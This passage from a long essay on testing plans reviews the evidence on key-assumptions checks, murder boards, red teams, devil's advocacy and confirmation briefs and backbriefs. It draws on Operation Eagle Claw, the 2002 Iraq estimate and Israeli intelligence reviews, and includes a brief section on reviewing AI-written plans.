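Coulthart, however, found no statistically significant relation between time pressure and analysts' use of the techniques. Training had the strongest association with use (0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1), followed by an analyst's opinion of the techniques' value (0.23). The survey covered only 80 people, so it could easily have missed a modest effect of time pressure. But the results suggest that some analysts who say they have no time for a check mean that they don't think it is worth the time.

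He also carried out a systematic review, searching and sampling the research by a set method instead of picking studies he already knew. He drew on a pool of more than 2,000 studies to look for evidence on 12 core techniques. He found moderate to strong evidence for three: brainstorming, devil's advocacy (in which someone argues against the favoured view), and the analysis of competing hypotheses. The key-assumptions check was not among them, but this doesn't mean that it fails, because a technique that nobody has studied properly would also be missing.

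Some of Coulthart's other findings suggest how to run a check. Face-to-face collaboration reduced creativity, which supports the advice to have people write down their assumptions before anyone speaks. Conflict tended to improve analysis, which is a reason to invite an outsider who will disagree. Weighing the evidence seemed to matter more than looking for evidence against a view, so a team should probably spend longer on how well it can support each premise than on collecting objections to it. The results of his own experiment were consistent with the findings on collaboration and weighing, but it had only 21 participants, all graduate students.

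### The case against structured techniques

Researchers were already debating whether the techniques improve analysis when the National Academies published *Intelligence Analysis* in 2011. In *Restructuring Structured Analytic Techniques in Intelligence* (2018), Welton Chang, Elissabeth Berdini, David Mandel and Philip Tetlock made the most influential criticism, arguing that the techniques' designers had overlooked two ways a procedure can worsen judgement.

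A key-assumptions check can lower analysts' confidence too much. Its designers worry about overconfidence, but analysts can also be underconfident, and a technique that always lowers confidence will make those analysts less accurate. Suppose an analyst puts the chance that a government survives the winter at 80%, then lists everything that would have to go right and lowers her estimate to 60%. If governments in this position survive 60% of the time, her average squared error falls from 0.28 to 0.24. If they survive 80% of the time, it rises from 0.16 to 0.20. The exercise feels equally rigorous in both cases, and she can't tell from her list of assumptions which case she is in.

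The other problem is noise, meaning random variation between judgements that ought to agree. Structured techniques break one large judgement into many small ones, which are supposed to be easier to get right. Chang and colleagues pointed out that nobody had tested whether this reduces noise or adds to it. Each extra rating gives people another chance to be inconsistent. In an assumptions check, one analyst may rate the assumption that the army is loyal as "supported" while another with the same reports rates it "uncertain", and either may answer differently a week later.

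Practitioners have defended the techniques partly by arguing that they target known weaknesses. Heuer and Pherson argued that a technique has "face validity" if it is designed to counter a proven problem in human thinking and appears to succeed. Gustafson makes a similar case in *Structured intelligence analysis for the modern military*, where he lists assumptions checks among the methods that force analysts to explain their reasoning and consider alternatives, and calls the biases they address predictable features of human thought. This is a good reason to try a check, but it leaves open the question Chang and colleagues raise. They accept that the biases are real and ask whether the techniques work.

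Defenders also say that critics measure the wrong thing. Tetlock found in two experiments that developing scenarios made people's predictions less accurate. Heuer and Pherson replied that intelligence agencies use scenarios to prepare policymakers for several futures, not to predict one. An assumptions check has a similar defence. Even if it doesn't improve the analyst's forecast, it benefits policymakers by showing them the premises, so they can reject one and reach a different conclusion. But most agencies also teach the techniques as protection against error, and to justify that they need evidence that the techniques improve accuracy.

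### The nearest experiments

The best evidence on accuracy comes from studies of the analysis of competing hypotheses. In this technique, analysts list the possible explanations, score how well each piece of evidence fits each one, and favour the explanation with the least evidence against it. Near the end, they test how far their conclusion depends on their assumptions, which is similar to a key-assumptions check.

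Early results were mixed. Artner and colleagues describe a 2000 study in which structured hypothesis testing markedly improved analysts' accuracy in one experiment and had little effect in another. In a 2004 experiment, the analysis of competing hypotheses reduced bias only among people who had never worked in intelligence.

*The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) reports a larger trial with 50 analysts in training at a British intelligence organization. The researchers randomly chose half to receive a half-day course in the technique. All 50 then had to work out which of four invented tribes a captured man belonged to, using 12 pieces of evidence about him, such as the language he spoke. The analysts knew how common each trait was in each tribe and each tribe's share of the population.

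The correct answer came from Bayes' theorem, a rule for updating a starting probability with new evidence. The Dengo made up 45% of the population and the Conda 30%, so before the evidence an analyst should have thought the man more likely to be Dengo. The evidence favoured Conda over Dengo by a little more than two to one, which raised the probability of Conda to 46% and lowered that of Dengo to 31%. The other two tribes were much less likely.

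| What the analysts did | Trained in the technique | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Tested their conclusion against changed assumptions | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Used the tribes' shares of the population | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Applied their scoring rule consistently | 1 of 25 | 4 of 9 |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own earlier working | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |
| Named the most probable tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |

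(Some untrained analysts left too little written work for the researchers to score, so their totals are lower in places.)

The training clearly made analysts test their assumptions, but it did not make them more accurate. Trained analysts scored evidence less consistently than untrained ones, as one would expect from Chang and colleagues' argument about noise. They also mostly ignored the tribes' shares of the population, which are not part of the technique. This mattered a great deal because the evidence alone barely distinguished the Conda from the Acanda, who made up only 5% of the population.

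The result applies only partly to the key-assumptions check. Dhami and colleagues told their analysts that the captive had taken a truth serum and that everything he said was accurate, and they supplied all the possible answers. Testing assumptions could hardly help, because the task contained almost no false premises. In real work, the most important premise may well be that the source is telling the truth. The analysts also worked alone, while a key-assumptions check relies on colleagues questioning each other.

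Dhami and colleagues argue that real problems are messier and would make the technique harder to use well. That seems right for scoring evidence but less convincing for finding assumptions, because a messy problem has more of them to find. They also describe a more relevant experiment with 20 students. Students whose software asked for the premises behind their conclusions stated their assumptions more explicitly than students using the ordinary technique. It is unclear whether this improved their conclusions.

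Beth Veinott, Gary Klein and Sterling Wiggins tested the pre-mortem more directly in an experiment reported in 2010. They had 178 people evaluate a plan for responding to an H1N1 flu epidemic. Some did a pre-mortem, imagining that the plan had failed and explaining why, while others criticized it in more common ways, such as listing its pros and cons. The pre-mortem reduced people's confidence in the plan more than the other methods did.

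Lowering confidence is useful if planners are overconfident, as they often are. But the experiment measured confidence, and nobody carried out the plan, so we don't know whether the doubts were justified. People who lose confidence in a sound plan may delay it or weaken it with unnecessary precautions.

In the 1990s Marvin Cohen and his colleagues tried to train US Navy officers to find hidden assumptions. They taught the officers to build a story that explained the evidence about an approaching ship or aircraft, and then to look for what the story took for granted. In one exercise, an instructor tells the officer that an infallible crystal ball has shown the assessment to be wrong, and asks how the evidence could still look as it does. An officer who thinks an aircraft is hostile because it is flying towards the ship and ignoring radio calls then has to explain the silence some other way,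 and may realize he had assumed the aircraft's radio was working.

In simulated scenarios, the trained officers noticed more evidence that conflicted with their assessments and considered more alternatives. In some scenarios they also agreed more often with an expert's view of the situation, though this is only a rough measure of accuracy because experts can be wrong. These results are the most encouraging for assumptions checks because the officers were looking for premises in their own reasoning. However, they had trained for it and were making quick decisions about a single contact, so a planning staff that runs through a checklist once, with no training, may gain much less.

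### Checking AI-written plans, and using AI to check

A more recent trial tested something close to an assumptions check on written plans. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) recruited 214 people to review plans and drafts that an AI system had produced for five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews or tidying the minutes of a council meeting. The researchers deliberately put a wrong step in one plan, left a necessary step out of another, and added irrelevant steps to a third.

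Each participant judged whether the work was ready to use, completed one of four procedures, and then judged the work again. One group picked a step and said what the AI might have assumed in choosing it. Another picked the most critical step and considered what would happen if it changed or failed. A third group did both exercises, and a control group clicked a button to proceed.

Naming assumptions was the most effective way to reduce overreliance, the tendency to accept AI work that contains errors, and it did not add to participants' mental effort. Combining the two exercises had no clear benefit and may have done harm, so adding more techniques to a staff's review may not improve it.

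Participants, however, thought the what-if exercise was more helpful, so their impressions in this trial did not match the results. This weakens one of the main arguments for structured techniques, because agencies rely heavily on analysts' and managers' impressions that the techniques work.

The trial differs from a staff's check in two ways. The participants reviewed a plan somebody else had made, and people usually find it easier to criticize another person's assumptions than their own. They could also choose an assumption from a list of suggestions instead of thinking of one themselves. So the trial gives good reason to have a fresh reader examine a plan's assumptions, but it provides less evidence about whether planners can find their own.

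In *Before the Action*, Zhong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 language models on 988 cases built from research papers, accident investigations, financial reports and similar documents. They removed the conclusions and asked each model to propose explanations worth investigating. In one condition, the model answered directly. In the other, it could choose from 12 techniques adapted from Heuer and Pherson's textbook, including an assumptions check, and apply several in sequence.

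A separate language model compared the answers in pairs, and the researchers turned these comparisons into ratings. The techniques raised one model's rating by 88 points and lowered another's by nearly 60. Just over 360 points separated the best model from the worst. Weaker models did not benefit more consistently than stronger ones. Zhong and colleagues suggest that some models lost possible explanations as they worked through the techniques.

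Because each model could combine several techniques, the results don't show whether the assumptions check caused these changes. The ratings also measured which answers the judge preferred, not whether the explanations were true. The judge's overall ranking agreed closely with that of human experts, so the preferences were not peculiar to one model. The results don't support the idea that a staff can improve any AI system's analysis just by telling it to use structured techniques.

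A narrower use of AI may be more promising. *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* (2026) includes a language-model prompt for finding the consequential assumptions in a finished research report, defined as choices for which a reasonable alternative could materially change a finding. This definition is much like Dewar's test of whether an assumption's failure would change the plan. A staff could adapt the prompt to get a second list of assumptions to compare with its own, but would still have to decide which suggestions mattered.

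### The assumptions nobody lists

The most serious concern about assumptions checks is that people may list the premises they already doubt and leave out the ones they haven't noticed. They would then discuss familiar uncertainties and become more confident in a plan whose real weakness they had missed.

Dewar's team examined the Army's concept for future warfare and found that the assumptions that mattered most were ones the writers had left implicit. Artner and colleagues found that many National Intelligence Council papers listed key assumptions at the front but offered no alternative hypotheses. One of the council's memos depended on a crucial assumption that the reviewers thought was open to challenge, and they recommended explicitly checking the evidence for and against it.

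The 2002 estimate on Iraq is a better test, because investigators later examined how analysts had reached their conclusions. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence reported in 2004 that analysts had collectively presumed that Iraq had active weapons programmes, and that the agencies had not used their formal methods to challenge this presumption. A presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb concluded in 2005 that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgements about Iraq's weapons.

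Some of the doubtful premises were already openly disputed. Iraq had tried to buy high-strength aluminium tubes, and the CIA believed they were for centrifuges to enrich uranium. Experts at the Department of Energy thought they were probably for rockets. The State Department's intelligence bureau agreed, and its dissent was printed in the estimate. An assumptions check would have added little here, because analysts had already identified the premise and needed a better way to settle their disagreement about it.

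Analysts also believed that Iraq obstructed inspectors because it had weapons to hide. They were aware of this belief but thought it too obvious to need much support. It made their conclusion very hard to disprove, because they could explain a lack of evidence as successful concealment. American investigators later concluded that Saddam Hussein had wanted to keep Iran uncertain about whether he still had such weapons. Asking why else he might obstruct inspectors, a question much like those in the third step of the key-assumptions check, could have raised this possibility beforehand, though it probably could not have confirmed it.

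An assumption about satellite photographs would have been much harder to find. Analysts saw more suspicious tanker trucks at sites they associated with chemical weapons, and took this as a sign of growing activity. The commission found that the apparent increase may have come from the United States photographing the sites more often. The analysts had unknowingly assumed that the rate of photography had stayed about the same, and they could hardly have listed that assumption because they did not know the collection schedule had changed.

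The objection therefore holds for only some assumptions. A check can help with premises that people hold openly and have stopped questioning. It is much less likely to find a premise that depends on a fact nobody in the room knows. An outsider who knows how the team gets its information can help. Here, someone who scheduled the satellites would have been more useful than another expert on Iraq.

Even if analysts had found the false premises, they might not have reached the right answer. The Senate committee criticized them for building new judgements on old ones without carrying the earlier doubts forward. Carrying those doubts forward would have made the estimate less certain, but it would not have shown that Iraq had no weapons. Robert Jervis, a political scientist who studied the failure, likewise thought that better analysis would have lowered the agencies' confidence without reversing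 their conclusion. Iraq had used chemical weapons in the 1980s and lied to inspectors in the 1990s, so it was reasonable, given what analysts knew, to believe that it still had them.

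## Putting a draft plan before a murder board

Planners checking their own work have trouble finding an assumption they all share. A murder board puts the plan in front of people who did not write it. In *Kill It with Fire*, a book about managing old computer systems, Bellotti describes the panel as deliberately combative, with members who try to kill the ideas as well as find flaws in them. Bellotti thinks a murder board suits only specific circumstances and should come before an extremely stressful event.

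Staffs use murder boards to test plans and to prepare people for hostile audiences. Pentagon officials often have colleagues grill them before they testify to Congress or brief the public, and hold a quick review called a "hot wash" afterwards.

A murder board meant to test a plan can easily end up preparing the presenter instead. Suppose a board asks the operations officer of the brigade on Route South Dakota how he knows the bridge will hold. A better answer would prepare him for a hearing, but to test the plan he needs an engineer to measure the bridge. A presenter who treats the session as practice may learn to defend a bad plan more smoothly without fixing it.

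The term "murder board" is American military slang, and it is unclear who coined it. It was familiar in the Pentagon by 1980, when six senior officers used it without explanation in their report on a failed hostage rescue.

In military planning, a red team is a group that systematically challenges a command's own reasoning. A standing red team stays with the command and can follow a plan for months, whereas a murder board meets for one plan or hearing and then disbands. The board therefore costs less, and its members have had less time to absorb the planners' way of thinking, but they also know less about the plan. Some commands also have "red cells", which imitate the enemy and mostly don't challenge the command's own assumptions.

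### Operation Eagle Claw

In November 1979, Iranian militants seized the American embassy in Tehran and took more than 50 Americans hostage. A joint task force spent five and a half months preparing to rescue them. The plan was for eight helicopters to fly nearly 600 nautical miles at night from the aircraft carrier Nimitz to Desert One, a landing site in the Iranian desert. There they would meet C-130 transport planes, refuel, pick up the rescue force and carry it to a hideout near Tehran. The task force's commander decided that the mission could continue only if at least six working helicopters reached Desert One.

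The helicopters took off on the evening of 24 April 1980. After about two hours, one crew saw a warning of rotor blade failure, landed and abandoned their helicopter. The others flew into two large clouds of dust and lost sight of each other. A second helicopter lost several instruments in the dust and turned back. Six arrived, between 50 and 85 minutes late, and one had a hydraulic failure that the crew could not repair in time. With five left, the commander called off the mission. As the force prepared to leave, a helicopter hit a C-130, and eight men died in the fire.

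The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, then asked six officers who had played no part in the operation to review it. Admiral James Holloway, a retired head of the Navy, led the group. The *Rescue Mission Report* (Joint Chiefs of Staff, 1980) gives the group's findings on 23 issues and lists the lack of independent review among the 11 major ones.

Early in the planning, the task force discussed forming a small, independent group of people experienced in special operations to review the plan as it developed. It decided against this because every additional person who knew about the rescue might reveal it, so the planners criticized their own work. They briefed the Joint Chiefs three times, and no "murder board" reviewed the plan before any of the briefings. The Chiefs also did without the staff officers who would normally have studied the plan for them. As far as Holloway's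 group could discover, nobody issued a complete written plan before the mission, so the Chiefs could not study one on their own and return with harder questions.

The task force had good reason for secrecy, because the captors might kill the hostages if they learned of the rescue before the rescuers reached the embassy. Its planners judged that a "conceivably minor improvement" in the plan did not justify risking a leak. They kept the secret until the force had left Iran, and Holloway's group was reluctant to call the precautions too strict.

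Even so, the group thought that a few carefully chosen reviewers would have added little risk. The task force already included pilots, mechanics, weather forecasters and intelligence officers, and some people loosely connected to it had guessed its purpose. Five retired generals seem a small addition to that number.

William Odom, a military officer on the National Security Council staff, read the full classified version and was much blunter. In *Memorandum From William Odom of the National Security Council Staff*, he told the president's national security adviser that the group had hedged its judgements to avoid openly blaming anyone. He had sat in on one of the briefings and wondered how the Chiefs "could know what they pretended to know" about the plan's feasibility. He accepted some blame because he had encouraged confidence in the operation after seeing too little of the rehearsals.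 He thought an outside review group of retired officers was "not a bad idea".

### Questions a board could have asked

The report explains the planners' reasoning on most issues, so a reader can reconstruct what they might have told a murder board in April 1980.

| Question | The planners' likely answer | What Holloway's group found |
|---|---|---|
| Why eight helicopters? | Experienced pilots recommended it, and 18 months of fleet data seemed to support it | Without the pressure for secrecy, a planner would probably have asked for 10 to 12 |
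| What if the pilots cannot see? | The forecasters are reliable, and the flight will turn back if the weather is too bad | The forecast missed the dust, and nobody had defined the minimum visibility |
| What have the pilots heard about the weather in Iran? | An intelligence officer briefs them on it | They had not heard about suspended dust, although the plan's weather annex had a table of how often it occurred |
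| How will a pilot who is alone know whether to continue? | Radio silence means that all is well | The pilot who turned back said he would have continued had he known it was clear at Desert One |
| Who is in charge at Desert One, and how will strangers recognize him? | The key people know each other | Some pilots did not know who was giving them orders |
| What if somebody drives past? | A team will block the road and detain them | The team stopped a bus with 44 people aboard, but a fuel truck's driver escaped |

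Anyone who knows how the mission ended can write good questions about dust. A board in April 1980 would probably have asked about obvious concerns such as the helicopters and the road, but it might well not have asked whether the pilots had seen a particular table in the weather annex.

How much a murder board catches depends partly on who is on it. Odom points out that when American forces raided the Son Tay prison camp in North Vietnam in 1970, C-130s with all-weather navigation equipment guided the helicopters. The planners of Eagle Claw did not consider this because they were confident that the weather would be clear and thought that flying aircraft with such different speeds together would complicate the flight. Leroy Manor, the general who commanded the Son Tay raid, had retired in 1978 and later sat on Holloway's group. If he had been on a murder board in early 1980, he would probably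 have asked why no planes were guiding the helicopters. Holloway's group concluded that guide planes would most likely have brought the missing helicopter to Desert One and let the mission continue.

A board could also have used simple arithmetic to examine the question about numbers. Suppose, with invented figures, that each helicopter has a 90% chance of reaching Desert One in working order and that failures are independent. The chance that at least six of eight arrive is then about 96%. If each helicopter's chance is 80%, the chance of getting at least six falls to about 80%. Sending ten helicopters would raise that to about 97%.

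So whether eight helicopters were enough depended heavily on their failure rate, which the planners had estimated from the fleet's record. A board member could have asked what the figure would be if that rate doubled on a long night flight at low altitude. Another could have asked about shared causes of failure, such as dust, because extra helicopters help less when the same problem can disable several at once.

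The planners might have had good answers. More helicopters would have been harder to hide and would have left less spare fuel at Desert One. Holloway's group thought on balance that the force should have been larger, but it also concluded that the plan was feasible, the decision to go ahead was justified, and none of its alternatives could have guaranteed success. A board might still have recommended going ahead with eight helicopters.

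### The missing full rehearsal

The task force trained hard but never rehearsed the whole operation with everyone present. It ran several joint exercises in the deserts of the western United States, and in December 1979 it replaced nine helicopter pilots after an exercise went badly. It tested the Desert One phase on 13 and 14 April with two C-130s and four helicopters. On the night of the operation, the site filled with more planes than anyone had practised with. Men shouted over the engines and saw each other as fuzzy shapes in the dark. The commander on the ground had no marked command post and no runners to carry his orders.

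Secrecy was again a major reason for the decision. The task force was reluctant to bring all the units together, and it believed the crews had practised desert operations enough. Holloway's group thought a full rehearsal would have been worth the risk, because it would probably have exposed the confusion about who was in command.

The group did not think that fixing this confusion would have saved the mission, because the commander called it off for lack of helicopters. A rehearsal in Arizona or Nevada could have shown that pilots did not recognize the ground commander, but it would have taken place in American weather, so someone had to ask about the weather in Iran.

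### How to run the board

Staffs have to work out much of the murder board procedure for themselves. The *Red Team Handbook* (version 9), from the University of Foreign Military and Cultural Studies, the Army's red-team school, names 48 practices, including devil's advocacy, the pre-mortem and the key-assumptions check, but not the murder board. The nearest thing to an official model is a standing panel that Holloway's group recommended for reviewing secret operations. The group's own method is also useful, because the group had to criticize a plan fairly while the planners were still around to object.

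**A murder board should meet when there is a written draft and time to change it.** Board members need to read the plan beforehand, which they could not have done for Eagle Claw, and meet early enough for planners to act on a serious objection. The task force settled on Desert One by 7 April, and the president approved the plan on 16 April for a launch on the 24th. A board that first met on the 15th could have asked about the road but would have had little hope of getting another site. When a plan keeps changing, as this one did, the board should meet again after any change that affects a key assumption.

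**Reviewers should be uninvolved in the planning, able to see the whole plan, and hard to ignore.** The proposed panel would have had five to seven senior officers, active or retired, with a chairman and members from all four services. They would have kept their security clearances current and met at least once a year, so that several could be called on quickly in a crisis. Members would have served no more than three years, to keep their viewpoint fresh. Holloway's group wanted them to stay out of the planning, since a reviewer who helps design a plan will probably defend it. It also suggested including someone from outside the military, such as a retired senior CIA officer.

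The board must be cleared for everything that the plan depends on. If it sees the flight plan but not the weather annex, it may give false reassurance by approving a flight that the weather makes unsafe. Planners can always cite secrecy as a reason to leave one more person out, and outside reviewers of AI developers have the same problem with commercial secrets. The commander can limit the risk of leaks by keeping the board small, but should still show it the whole plan.

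**Each member should prepare questions alone.** In Holloway's group, every member listed everything that troubled him about the mission before the group combined the lists. A member of a murder board might start with the planners' list of key assumptions and ask to see the evidence for each, because "the bridge is sound" and "an engineer measured it on Tuesday" can sound equally confident in a briefing. The member should then look for assumptions missing from the list.

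**The board should write down the answers, including the planners' reasons.** For each issue, Holloway's group recorded what happened, why the planners had done it, what they could have done instead, the pros and cons of that alternative, and how much it mattered. The group dropped alternatives that proved impractical or clearly worse. A murder board can use the same headings with small changes. For the Eagle Claw helicopters, it might have recorded that the planners chose eight based on fleet data, that the carrier could take more, that more would be harder to hide, and that the whole mission depended on the number. "I don't know" is an acceptable answer, as long as somebody has to find out by a stated time.

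**The commander should make the decision and hear the objections directly from the board.** The proposed panel would have advised the Joint Chiefs and had no veto. The plan's author has a stake in the plan, so he should not summarize the board's findings. A commander who goes ahead despite an objection should write down why. He may be right to go ahead, since a board can object to any risk but is not responsible for rescuing the hostages.

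Minority views should reach the commander too. Holloway's group agreed in advance to include dissents, although in the end it had none.

### Assigned critics and real dissenters

Board members are to some extent playing a role, since they attack the plan because it is their job and may privately think it is fine. Researchers have studied a simpler version, the assigned devil's advocate. They often compare it with dialectical inquiry, in which someone also presents a counter-plan based on different assumptions, and with consensus groups, whose members just try to agree.

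In a 1986 laboratory experiment, David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan compared consensus with two forms of structured conflict: devil's advocacy, which uses assigned critics, and dialectical inquiry. Groups that used either form made better recommendations and worked from better assumptions than consensus groups did, and those using dialectical inquiry had the best assumptions. However, members of the consensus groups were happier with their groups and accepted the decisions more readily.

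Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision‐making*, found that instructing members to argue helps by making better use of their existing abilities. Groups that used a devil's advocate or dialectical inquiry produced significantly better recommendations and assumptions than the average of their members working individually, while consensus groups did not.

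In a 1990 meta-analysis of earlier experiments, Charles Schwenk found that devil's advocacy led to better decisions than giving people only an expert's recommendation. Receiving only a recommendation is fairly close to a commander's usual position, because a staff briefing is largely an expert recommendation.

Devil's advocates also seem to help when each member of a group knows something that the others don't, as the weather forecasters and pilots did in Eagle Claw. In the *Uncovering hidden profiles* experiment, groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups in free discussion. They also had more personal conflict, which could make it harder for a staff to work together afterward and carry out the decision.

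*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) found that a minority who really disagreed did better than three versions of an assigned devil's advocate, judged by the number and quality of the solutions that people produced. In one version, the group knew that the advocate personally held the assigned view. In another, it knew that the advocate held the opposite view, and in the third it did not know what the advocate believed.

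The first version is the surprising one because the advocate believed the argument and the group knew it, yet being assigned to make it apparently weakened its effect. An earlier study by Nemeth's team suggests why. People who had faced a devil's advocate mostly thought of more support for their original view, while those who had faced real dissent thought more widely. A planner at a murder board may likewise spend the session inventing defences of the plan.

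Charlan Nemeth, the psychologist who led this work, argues in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) that organizations want the benefits of dissent without the conflict and dislike that come with it. Role-play appeals to them because it seems to offer this.

The two sets of results are compatible, since an assigned critic is better than none but not as good as a real dissenter. *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (2009) suggests that a staff should try to have both. In its experiment, three-person groups repeatedly decided how to divide money between two alternatives. Groups were less inclined to persist with a losing investment when their members had started with different preferences and they also used a devil's advocate.

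A commander setting up a board should therefore look for people who already doubt the plan. If there are none, the critics need time to develop real doubts. Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making* contrasts a ten-minute exercise with spending several days writing pages on why the decision is wrong and then facing questions about them. It describes the second approach as about as close to authentic dissent as an organization can get without an actual dissenter.

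None of these experiments tested a murder board. They used small groups and artificial decisions, and nobody's career depended on the result. Real planners have spent months on their plan and may defend it harder, and their critics may have to question a superior. But a board of experts who have studied the plan for a week should find more problems than one person who was told to disagree a few minutes earlier.

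### Making dissent permanent

A commander who dislikes criticism can choose not to convene a board. One solution is to make the critics a permanent part of the organization, as Israel has done for about half a century.

In 1973, Israeli military intelligence believed that Egypt would not go to war until it had weapons that could strike deep inside Israel, and that Syria would not fight without Egypt. Its analysts explained away many signs of preparation, and both countries attacked on 6 October. A commission of inquiry under Shimon Agranat criticized the government's dependence on assessments from a single body. Military intelligence then set up a small review unit, often called the devil's advocate office. As Yosef Kuperwasser, a former head of military intelligence's research division, described it in 2007, the unit's experienced and respected officers criticized the analysts' papers, wrote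 papers arguing the opposite, and could send them straight to the senior decision-makers.

This meets most of the conditions for a good murder board. But on 7 October 2023, Hamas attacked from Gaza and killed about 1,200 people. The *New York Times* reported that autumn that Israeli intelligence had obtained a detailed Hamas plan for such an attack more than a year before, and that officers had judged it beyond Hamas's abilities. The military's inquiry, released in February 2025, found that intelligence officers had believed for years that Hamas was deterred and did not want a full-scale war.

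The review unit was clearly not enough to overturn this belief. Its officers may have shared it, which is a risk when critics read the same reports as the analysts and work near them. Or they may have argued against it, in which case their readers had probably learned to discount them. An office that must always argue the opposite will usually be wrong, because the standard assessment is usually right, and after enough false alarms a true one looks much the same. Neither possibility shows that the unit was useless over 50 years, since nobody hears about the surprises it prevented.

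The US military took a similar step after the 2003 invasion of Iraq and has since largely reversed it. Gerber (2026), in *Who Stress-Tests U.S. War Plans?*, writes that the Army founded its red-team school at Fort Leavenworth in 2004 (the school's own handbook gives 2005). Within a decade, many of the commands that run American operations in a region had their own red teams. The Army closed the school in 2021 and named no successor, though some teaching continues in scattered courses and online modules. Many commands kept their red cells but disbanded their standing red teams.

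In 2012 and 2013, Gerber served on the red team at Central Command, which covers the Middle East. The command's plans then assumed that Afghan forces could hold off the Taliban after the international mission ended, and that President Bashar al-Assad's government in Syria would soon collapse. Her team challenged both assumptions. The Taliban took Kabul in 2021, and Assad stayed in power until December 2024.

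The planners listened politely and accepted that the red team might be right. But they had no order to write a plan for that case, no incentive to complicate their work, and no duty to show the alternatives to the decision-makers. So the team's warnings had little effect on the formal plans.

Gerber chose these examples, and she doesn't say how often the team raised false alarms. The examples still show that a critic can be right and be believed without changing anything.

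She wants permanent red teams only at commands that plan constantly for major wars, such as those for Europe and the Pacific, rather than at every command as before. Other commands could bring in outside reviewers for big exercises and plan updates. All planners would learn to test assumptions, perhaps starting with a two-hour module, and would have to audit their main assumptions at every plan review. Commands could also use forecasts to decide when to recheck an assumption.

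Gerber's most useful proposal, which would take little effort to adopt, is probably to hold military planners to the same rule as American intelligence analysts. Since 2015, those analysts have had to state their core assumptions, present credible alternatives and record why they set those alternatives aside. Planners would likewise have to present the red team's findings to the commander and give written reasons, under their own names, for rejecting any of them.

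## Checking understanding with confirmation briefs and backbriefs

Even after a murder board has reviewed a plan, the people who must carry it out may not understand it the way the planners do. A commander can check their understanding by having them explain the plan, first in a confirmation brief right after the order and then in a backbrief once they have made their own plans.

### The confirmation brief

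*Types of Rehearsals*, part of a 1991 US Army lessons-learned newsletter, says subordinates should cover their list of tasks as well as the intent, the unit's task and purpose, and its relation to other units' missions. They name every task that the order states or implies, such as clearing a roadblock when the order says only to secure Route South Dakota. They should not leave the place where the commander gave the order until they can do this.

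All the key leaders attend, including those responsible for supplies, so each one hears what the others think they are supposed to do. *Rehearsal Types, Techniques, and Considerations* suggests having a sergeant draw several sketch maps on large sheets of paper while the commander is still talking, so that the leaders have something to point at when he finishes.

The commander listens for any difference between the subordinate's account and what he meant. If the subordinate reads the order back word for word, the commander learns little about whether he understood it. It helps to listen for the purpose as carefully as for the task. For example, a battalion commander may know that he must hold a junction but think the purpose is to stop the enemy from escaping, when it is to keep a convoy of lorries moving. He could then park his vehicles across the road and block the convoy.

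This takes a few minutes, and a leader can ask for it after any instruction. The 1991 newsletter recommends it especially when people are tired or new to the job.

### The backbrief

Subordinates give a backbrief once they have a plan to present. The U.S. Army's *Staff Reference Guide Volume I* (2020) has subordinate leaders explain their actions in turn, from the start of the mission to the finish. In a battalion, the commander or the operations officer usually hears them. The best place for a backbrief is a spot overlooking the area of operations, because a hill that looked minor on the map may hide half the road.

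The guide places backbriefs after subordinates have had time to complete their plans, which is hard to combine with the advice to hold backbriefs early. A commander with enough time can do both by hearing an outline first and the finished plan later.

The commander listens for whether the subordinate's plan would achieve its purpose, whether it relies on help nobody has promised, and whether it reveals a problem in the commander's own concept. He is likely to miss such a problem if he treats the session as a test of the subordinate.

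Officers from different services may use these names differently. The 1991 newsletter called both procedures backbriefs. In Marine Corps University's *8-23 Brief Purpose*, a page from a planning course, the confirmation brief also covers how subordinates intend to accomplish the mission and lets the senior staff look for gaps in its own plan. A companion page, *8-22 Confirmation Brief*, places the confirmation brief later than the Army does, after the briefing and drills that hand a plan over to the people who will run the operation. In a headquarters with several services, telling people what to cover is safer than asking for either brief by name.

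### A misread task

Suppose the brigade's order for Route South Dakota tells one battalion to "screen" the hills north of the road. In Army usage, a screening force watches for the enemy and gives early warning, while a guard force also fights to hold the enemy off. In the confirmation brief, the battalion commander correctly says that she will screen the hills so that the convoy can pass safely. That evening she comes back with her plan.

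"Two companies dig in along this ridge by midnight," the battalion commander says, "and I keep the third behind them to counterattack." The brigade commander asks what she has further north. "Nothing. I need everyone on the ridge if we're going to stop the enemy there." He tells her he doesn't want her to stop them. "I want you to see them early and tell me. The reserve does the fighting."

She looks at the map again. "Then I'd put small posts on these two hills instead. They'd spot vehicles about 25 minutes before they reached the road. How long does the reserve need to get there?" The operations officer works it out and says 40 minutes.

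The battalion commander had misread her task, and the confirmation brief did not reveal this because she used the right word for the task. The brigade commander had also made a mistake, because his reserve would have arrived 15 minutes late even if she had done exactly what he wanted. He can now move the reserve closer or ask her to put the posts further out. Nobody could have found the delay right after the order, because nobody had yet worked out where the posts would go or how much warning they would give.

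His question about what lay further north mattered because she would probably have said yes if he had asked only whether she had everything she needed.

### Why telling the plan step by step exposes gaps

People often think they understand something until they try to explain it. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil published experiments on this effect, which they called the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes the procedure. Participants rated, on a seven-point scale, how well they understood how 48 things work, such as zips and can openers. They then wrote explanations of four of them, in which each step had to cause the next. They also answered a question that required knowing the mechanism and read an expert's explanation, then rated their understanding again.

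Participants rated their own understanding of how things work lower after trying to explain it than before. According to *Effect of asking questions and providing knowledge on attitudes toward organic foods*, Rozenblit and Keil think this happens because people seldom have to give such explanations and so don't notice what they don't know.

Later researchers have found the illusion in children and in both novice and expert adults. *Too humble for words* (2023) calls the drop in ratings a consistent finding. The result for experts matters because a battalion commander with many years of experience may feel that he needs no practice at describing an attack.

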